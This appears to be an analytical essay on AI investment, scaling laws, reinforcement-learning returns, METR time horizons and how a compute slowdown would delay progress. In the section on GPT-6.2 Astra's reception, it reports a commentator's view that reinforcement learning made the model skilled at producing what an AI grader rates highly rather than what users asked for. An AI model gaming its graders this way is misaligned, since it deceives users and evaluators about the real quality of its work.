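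In February 2026, The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* argued that the companies could hardly cut spending without wrecking their share prices, because a cut would signal that they had lost faith in AI. That incentive may have changed by late October, when investors were punishing them for spending. Alphabet and Amazon shares fell sharply, while Microsoft, which had kept its budget in check, lost only 0.2% the day after its results. One quarter doesn't prove much, but a chief executive who wanted to slow down could now justify it to shareholders more easily. Competition still discourages cuts, since each company fears running short of computing power while its rivals keep building.

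A company could also pull back without cancelling anything. In July, Meta was reportedly developing a business to rent out its computing capacity, and Mark Zuckerberg had said in May that this was an option if Meta ever felt it had overbuilt, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*. Renting out chips would leave the world's supply of computing power unchanged and might help developers that are short of it.

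The neoclouds are the most likely to cancel orders, but they make up only about 8% of the spending in the UBS forecast that Asianet Newsable reported. If their share of forecast spending is the same in 2027 and they buy nothing that year, total spending would still grow by about 29% instead of 40%.

But the 8% excludes SpaceX, another borrower that worries lenders. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, up from $88 billion of total investment in 2026, according to Finance.ua. The $278 billion is about a fifth of UBS's forecast for the whole industry and nearly four times what SpaceX raised when it went public in June. The growth of computing power in 2027 therefore depends more on whether lenders and shareholders will fund SpaceX's plan than on whether CoreWeave survives.

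If large buyers cut their budgets, computing power would probably fall by less than spending. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher prices for memory and other components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion*. Weaker demand would lower those prices, so the remaining money would buy more. The cuts would also take time to affect computing power, because a company short of money would normally finish the data centres it had almost paid for and cancel those it had barely started.

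## Whether more computing power still buys better models

Even for a company with plenty of cash and chips, buying more chips makes sense only if the extra compute produces a better model and customers will pay enough for the improvement to cover its cost. Scaling laws describe how a model's predictions of text improve with more compute, but not how much that improvement is worth.

### What ten times the compute buys

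OpenAI researchers published an influential scaling law in 2020. If $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ is its training compute and $k$ is a constant, then

$$L = k\,C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%.

| Increase in training compute | Fall in prediction error |
|---|---|
| 1.4x (a year of cheaper hardware) | 1.7% |
| 4x (a year of recent growth) | 6.7% |
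| 10x | 11% |
| 70x (roughly GPT-3 to GPT-4) | 19% |
| 1,000,000x | 50% |

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord rearranges the formula to show how much compute a given accuracy requires. If accuracy is one divided by the error, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that steeply. On the estimate Ord uses, better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but it still rises just as steeply with accuracy.

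A small fall in error can still be a large gain in usefulness. Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose. Suppose the error is 3.0 and 1.7 of that is unavoidable. An 11% cut brings the total to 2.67, but the avoidable part falls by a quarter, from 1.3 to 0.97. The error is also an average over all tokens, and even a weak model predicts most of them well, so much of the improvement comes from the difficult ones, such as the result of a calculation. By the formula, the error fell by only about a fifth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet users could easily see that each model was better.

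But lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though scaling further reversed some of those results. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate the claim that error falls as a power law from the claim that new abilities appear as it falls. They argue that nobody can test the second claim, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Investors are mostly paying for those abilities. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, doubts that a model needs to settle open mathematical conjectures to provide a taco recipe, so current models may already be good enough for some customers.

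Ord accepts that revenue could grow much faster than accuracy. Ten times the compute raises accuracy by only 12% under the formula. If compute didn't get cheaper, that 12% gain would have to bring in ten times the revenue to keep up with costs.

### Why reinforcement learning may get expensive

The 2020 formula describes pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning (RL) improves models even less for each extra unit of compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts showing how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. OpenAI published the charts with o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Using 100 times as much compute for each answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much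 RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. This fits a later chart for o3, the next model, whose score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much RL compute.

Ord then uses earlier estimates that 1,000 times more compute per answer (inference) improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would take a million times more RL compute to match that improvement, which is about the gain from one GPT generation to the next.

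RL was still a bargain at first, because developers started with so little of it. The table sets the cost of pre-training at 1 and shows how the total training cost changes each time a developer increases RL tenfold.

| RL cost before | RL cost after | Total training cost multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 |

A chart from xAI suggested that RL for Grok 4 already cost as much as pre-training in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL at the other leading developers. After that, most gains would have to come from letting models think longer, which costs money every time someone uses the model. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that scaling up thinking time would probably run into similar diminishing returns.

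Ord's evidence is thin because it comes from one developer and mostly from one exam, and OpenAI removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. Ord also assumes that GPT-5 had about ten times as much RL as o3. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling the compute for the later stages of training was at least as useful as tripling it for pre-training. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a gain from RL. RL teaches models to make good use of longer answers, and Ord credits most of the resulting improvement to the length rather than to RL. But Epoch also thought the period when this later training could be scaled up cheaply would end soon, not much more than a year after September 2025.

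### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between compute and performance has become very uncertain. Her main evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that she finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions and letting models reason step by step.

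Llama 3 8B also scores higher than Falcon 180B on the Epoch Capabilities Index (116.3 versus 111.7), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. But a model's size isn't the same as its training compute. Epoch AI points out that developers began training smaller models on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but Llama 3 took more compute to train and scores nine points higher. Developers also use large models to write training data for small ones, so a small model can benefit from compute that isn't counted in its own training total.

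Hooker's comparisons also mix models from different years. Within a single family, where developers use similar methods and about the same amount of data, the larger model usually scores higher. Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. The gain per tenfold increase in size fell from about 11 points between the first two models to about 5 between the last two.

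Hooker told Fortune that compute used for inference gives much better value than compute used for pre-training, and that most developers won't quadruple the size of their models every year because the current architecture is saturating. She doesn't claim that compute has stopped mattering. She has a commercial interest in being right. Her start-up, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million to build models that adapt to new tasks without expensive retraining (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*).

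### Progress since 2024

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues, in Dubach's summary, that anyone could see the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4 without a benchmark, while the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were small enough to need careful measurement. In an older essay, Marcus warned that models might not improve with scale at some tasks, such as understanding what a speaker implies. He cited an unpublished estimate that scaling up to master the BIG-bench benchmarks would take more than a quarter of American electricity. Models have become far better since then, yet the largest training run of 2025 needed only a tiny fraction of the American electricity supply.

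The index also gives little support to the claim about GPT-5. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113, the original GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150, so the second gain was nearly twice the first. It may have seemed small because OpenAI released several better models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users got the improvement gradually.

The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. When Ord published the RL argument in October 2025, the record was 150.3. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, a rise a little faster than the trend.

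Scores on individual benchmarks have risen even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the foundation's standard software, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The run in the adapted software cost $4,100, compared with $24,200 for the standard run. Both runs used the same model, so the gap of almost 30 percentage points came from the software around it rather than from extra training.

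This rules out a general stall up to late 2026, but it doesn't refute Ord. Each year, scores have risen by a fixed amount while the leading developers' compute has tripled or quadrupled. Investors therefore have to fund several times more compute each year for the same improvement, which is what Ord means by poor scaling. Ord agrees that progress over time has been impressive. Investors can accept the rising cost as long as revenue rises with it, and AI Futures Project's formula, in which revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, suggests that it has so far.

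The acceleration may also be narrower than the index implies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and tested how well they predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. All three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and RL works best. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

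### How much came from larger training runs

Much of the improvement since GPT-4 did not come from larger final training runs. Epoch found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, o3, scored 147.1 on the index in April 2025, 21 points above GPT-4. Grok 4 used about 25 times GPT-4's compute and scored 146.9 three months later.

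GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch says this was because OpenAI had found something cheaper to scale up than pre-training. In Epoch's illustrative figures, GPT-4.5 needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. With reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training would have given the same performance. OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding.

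GPT-4.5's results were consistent with the scaling law. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should help, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least that well. OpenAI was apparently disappointed anyway. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which would have been a serious commercial problem.

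Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch estimates that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, once experiments are included. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs, but OpenAI has not published the training compute figure that would show whether it did.

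Epoch's 2026 study of acceleration doesn't separate the possible causes. Developers started using more RL, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months. Comparing closely related models on the index separates them a little better:

| Comparison | Main difference | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B to 405B | About six times the training compute | 125.5 to 129.0 |
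| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning training and longer answers | 133.1 to 139.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct to Thinking, July 2025 | Reasoning training and longer answers | 139.0 to 144.8 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | More compute for each answer | 158.7 to 161.7 |

Adding reasoning gave a large jump of about six points each time, but the record rose 26 points between September 2024 and June 2026, so a single switch to reasoning can't explain most of that rise. Developers must have kept improving their reasoning models after the first ones.

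The Llama family also shows roughly how much scale alone contributes. Its scores rose about 8 points per tenfold increase in size across the whole range, and about 5 points among its largest models. If training compute grew 4x a year, larger runs would add 3 to 5 points a year, or between a fifth and a third of the 14 points that the leading models actually gained. The rest would come from reasoning, more inference and better methods. This estimate applies results from 2024 to much stronger models. It also probably understates the importance of compute, because researchers need many chips to discover better methods.

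### Better scores and unhappy users

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2, the most capable called Astra and a cheaper model for everyday work called Sol. Astra scored 62 points on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Astra and Fable were level on Epoch's index. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. That comparison is somewhat favourable to Astra, because OpenAI ran Fable at its most expensive setting and Astra one step below its most expensive setting, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports.

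Mowshowitz found that reactions to Astra were mostly negative, with complaints that it solved very hard problems but misjudged what people wanted. Every, a media and software company that tests new models on its own work, reported that nobody on its 30-person team who tried Astra switched back to it. They found that its writing was worse than before and that it stopped too early when building software. People working on difficult mathematics were much happier with it. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI needed to do more to make its models nice to work with. Mowshowitz collected these opinions from people who chose to post them, so they don't show what the average customer thought.

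RL may have contributed to the problem. It strengthens whatever behavior an automatic check rewards, and Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when this isn't what the user asked for. If so, using more compute for RL could keep raising test scores without making the model much more pleasant or reliable to use.

Stronger competition probably explains more of OpenAI's revenue shortfall than GPT-6.2 does, although the Wall Street Journal's sources mostly blamed GPT-6.2. That model was on sale for only the last two weeks of the two months in which revenue was flat. Mynavi News notes that before it came out, Fable 5.2 had overtaken the previous Astra on some coding tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten the previous Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at a lower price per token.

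An improvement that customers like can also reduce revenue. Sol scored 57, about the same as the previous Astra, but cost $1.01 per test task instead of $6.24. A customer satisfied with the previous Astra could switch to Sol and pay about a sixth as much for the same work. OpenAI would then have to sell that customer about six times as many tasks to earn the same amount.

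## How far AI progress would slow if spending slowed

If spending slowed, compute would grow more slowly, but progress might not slow by as much because AI models also improve when researchers find better methods. To estimate the effect, forecasters need a measure of capability that keeps rising as models improve. Most use the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

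### Time horizons

METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that gives each model's chance of success at tasks of different lengths, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

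METR measured a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, about 4 minutes for GPT-4, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR originally found that AI time horizons doubled every seven months. After adding new tasks in January 2026, it put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, which is a reasonable middle value.

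The measure has well-known weaknesses. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are all ones a computer can score, that none involves working with other people, and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. A horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an engineer for a day and a half.

### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what slower compute growth would do to time horizons. They start from two equations:

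$$Y = F(AC)$$

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

In the first equation, $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling the compute. The second equation gives how fast the methods improve, which depends on $E$, the compute researchers use for experiments, and on how much they have already discovered. A larger $\lambda$ means extra experiments help more, and a larger $\beta$ means new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

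Dividing the second equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This ratio stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so efficiency ends up growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of experimental compute. If experimental compute grows more slowly, the extra experiments no longer make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress in methods slows too.

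If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total compute, then

$$\text{growth of horizon} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of compute}$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. Everything in front of the last term is a constant, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves as well. Growth rates here are logarithmic. Half of 4x a year is 2x a year, because two years at 2x give the same increase as one year at 4x.

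Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. The constant is then about 0.89, so horizons grow almost as fast as compute. This fits the older data fairly well. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year, which under the formula requires compute to grow about 3.8x a year, close to the measured rate.

The second equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute for experiments slows progress much more than a shortage of people to design them does. They point out that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on existing chips. When they add a growing number of human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A company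 short of money would probably also hire fewer people, which would move the figure back towards 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for AI models trained with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

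Whitfill and colleagues fitted lines with one shared slope to all 30 data points and got an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean perfectly straight lines with identical slopes. The largest models fell somewhat below the lines. One likely reason is that Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error, and the R² rose to 0.949.

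A line that bends downwards fits slightly better still, at 0.972, which would mean each further increase in compute adds less to the horizon than the last. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two model families. It also tests only the first equation. Because it compares models trained with the same methods, it can't test the claim that better methods depend on compute for experiments. That claim comes from economic theory and estimates of OpenAI's past growth.

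### What a slowdown would delay

The Information reported in September 2025 how much OpenAI planned to spend on compute up to 2030. Whitfill and colleagues used this plan in their model and assumed that hardware would keep getting cheaper at its usual rate. In their projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

In this forecast, AI systems can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute growth continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. One-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only two years, or by seven with the line that bends downwards.

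Models have since improved faster than the trend in this forecast, so a newer starting point is more useful. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, a little above METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4 \text{ times}$$

At four months per doubling, this takes about 13.5 months. If that pace goes with compute growth of 4x a year and the proportional rule holds, slower growth has these effects:

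| Compute growth per year | Doubling time of the horizon | From 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| 2.5x | 6 months | 20 months |
| 2x | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.55x (Nesov's estimate for the years after 2028) | 13 months | 3.6 years |
| 1.4x (a stall) | 16 months | 4.6 years |

So even a stall wouldn't put one-month tasks decades away. It would matter much more for a goal that needs ten or twenty further doublings.

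### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The proportional rule has not predicted the years since 2024 well. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons now grow about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. If the exponential growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute, compute growth should have risen from 4x a year to almost 20x, but nobody has found an increase close to that size.

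Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it was cheap to scale up at first. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. In that case, the rule could still hold over the long run.

Part of the acceleration could also be measurement error. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left its horizon very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon were really 5 hours, progress since GPT-5 would have roughly followed the old seven-month trend. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But Cotra had predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 and already thought in March that this was much too low.

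METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

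Data from inside OpenAI suggest that AI is progressing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the company's internal task horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks over messy ones. However, the data cover only four months at one company.

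The best evidence against strict proportionality comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was 1.9x as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

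So progress can speed up a lot while compute growth stays the same. But this doesn't show that progress would continue if compute growth fell, because the data only cover years when the leading developers' compute grew quickly.

### Estimates of progress in methods

People who expect better methods alone to sustain progress can point to how fast methods have improved. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) said that the year's large gains had come mostly without larger training runs, and concluded that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau. But developers were still increasing their spending on research compute, so those gains don't show what would happen if that spending also stopped growing.

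Researchers can't observe progress in methods directly, so they usually measure how much models have improved, subtract what extra compute should have contributed, and attribute the rest to methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result in pre-training fell to a third of its previous level each year. Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole training process is a fall to a tenth each year. Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress, especially in small models.

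The last column of the table shows what these rates would mean if compute growth fell from 4x to 1.4x a year and methods kept improving at the same pace. For example, if methods contribute 3x a year, total growth would fall from 12x (3 × 4) to 4.2x (3 × 1.4) a year, which is 58% of the original growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Speed of progress left in a stall |
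|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5x | 41% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5x | 54% |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 3x | 58% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole process | 3.5x | 60% |
| Ho, whole process | 10x | 72% |

Under the proportional rule, only 24% would be left. Whether methods depend on compute therefore matters more than which of the middle estimates is right. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval around Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5x runs from 1.9x to 37x.

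### AI systems as researchers

AI systems might also speed up the search for better methods enough to make up for slower compute growth. METR's best guess is that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from using AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR found few fully autonomous contributions. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

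If research went twice as fast, compute grew half as fast, and the two effects cancelled out, Anthropic's AI progress would return to about its 2024 and 2025 pace. That would be a real slowdown from late 2026, but far from a plateau.

METR's result warrants caution because its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.3x to 3x, its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The case for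 lasting acceleration depends on three unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would become strong enough to sustain itself. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Progress could then keep accelerating even if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed, provided that

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per index point} \times \text{index points from better methods} > 1$$

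They set the return to research at 1 because research inputs and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third factor at 6.5, which means that making methods 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The product is then about 0.6. At this level, AI is already adding to progress, but the acceleration would die out without growth in compute or staff.

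The true value could easily be lower. The fourfold gain is self-reported by employees, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The 6.5 also implies a gain of 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute, while the Llama models gained only 5 to 8 points per tenfold increase in size. With those figures, the product would be 0.2 to 0.3.

But the value is probably rising. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff thought its best internal model made them 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported a few months earlier. If the models gained 5 index points in between, productivity rose 15% per point, right at the threshold. If they gained 10, it rose 7%. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

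AI agents doing research on their own have done less well. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% cost them roughly $2,500 in labour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Each AI agent could spend up to $10,000, but progress mostly stopped after the first few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick only the low apples, because they find the easier improvements and leave the harder ones to people.

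A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's authors describes the evidence for any particular bottleneck as not overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's investigation of Anthropic also found no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, though METR had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

### Why better methods may need more compute

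Researchers have to test an idea for a better training method before it is of much use, and testing takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its products. If AI systems produced ten times as many ideas but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Researchers could choose better experiments or run smaller ones, but nobody knows how much this would help. One study tried to measure how well extra researchers can replace experimental compute, but its results were inconclusive.

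Some methods also work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates show methods improving 2.5x a year for frontier models but only 1.5x for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

$$\text{capability} = \min(\text{methods}, \text{compute}) \times \text{compute}$$

Suppose methods and compute are both at 100, and capability is 10,000. Making the methods ten times better leaves capability at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to use them. Increasing compute tenfold as well raises capability to 1,000,000.

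Researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because developers were building large models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Progress would probably slow while they changed direction, then recover somewhat.

AI assistants also need chips, but they cost much less than experiments. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, coding agents for 5,000 researchers would cost about $750 million over 250 working days, or 1.5% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. A company short of cash would therefore probably keep its AI assistants and cut experiments or training runs.

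### Slower growth, flat spending and a crash

If money runs short, spending could rise more slowly, stay flat, or crash. The table gives estimates of how long the horizon would take to go from 16 hours to a working month in each case. One column uses the proportional rule, and in the other, methods are assumed to improve 3x a year whatever happens to compute. In the flat case, compute grows as in the earlier example, where buyers keep spending the same amount on chips that get cheaper. In the crash case, compute doesn't grow for two years and then doubles every year.

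| Path | Compute growth | If methods depend on compute | If methods improve 3x a year anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4x a year | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Slower growth | 2x a year | 27 months | 19 months |
| Flat spending | 1.84x, then 1.64x, then 1.55x | 37 months | 20 months |
| Crash | none for two years, then 2x a year | 51 months | 28 months |

Flat spending would slow AI progress only a little at first, at least for developers that own their chips. The slowdown would become more serious after two or three years.

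The 51-month estimate for a crash is probably too high. Under the proportional rule, progress stops as soon as compute stops growing, but researchers with a fixed number of chips would keep making discoveries for a while. If twice as many experiments produce discoveries twice as fast, Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply that methods would improve about 2.3x in the first year without compute growth and 1.5x in the second, down from 3.7x a year before. A 16-hour horizon would grow to about 23 hours after one year and 28 after two.

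Installed chips would also keep running after a crash, although they lose their value much faster than the optical fibre from the telecom boom. A bankrupt neocloud's chips would go to its creditors or a buyer, who would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. If rents halved, a developer with an unchanged budget could rent twice as much compute, equal to six months of growth at 4x a year. But rents would fall that far only if demand for AI fell too. If lenders panicked while customers kept paying, as CoreWeave's customers were doing in late 2026, the chips would stay busy and expensive to rent.

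A developer could also move chips from inference to research. Serving users accounted for about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Moving all of that compute to research would increase the company's research compute by about half, which is less than four months of growth at 4x a year. The company would also lose nearly all its revenue, so the switch would make sense only for chips that customers had stopped using.

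Shifting compute from experiments to final training runs would produce a larger gain. A developer that used 10% of its research compute for final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could make those runs five times larger by raising the share to 50%. By Whitfill and colleagues' slope, that would roughly double the time horizon. But a developer could make this shift only once, and it would leave little more than half as much compute as before for the experiments that lead to later improvements.

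None of these estimates includes the time needed to build data centres and train models. If companies cut their orders in 2027 but finished the sites they had already started, models released in 2028 would still benefit from the earlier spending, and the slowdown might not be visible until 2029.
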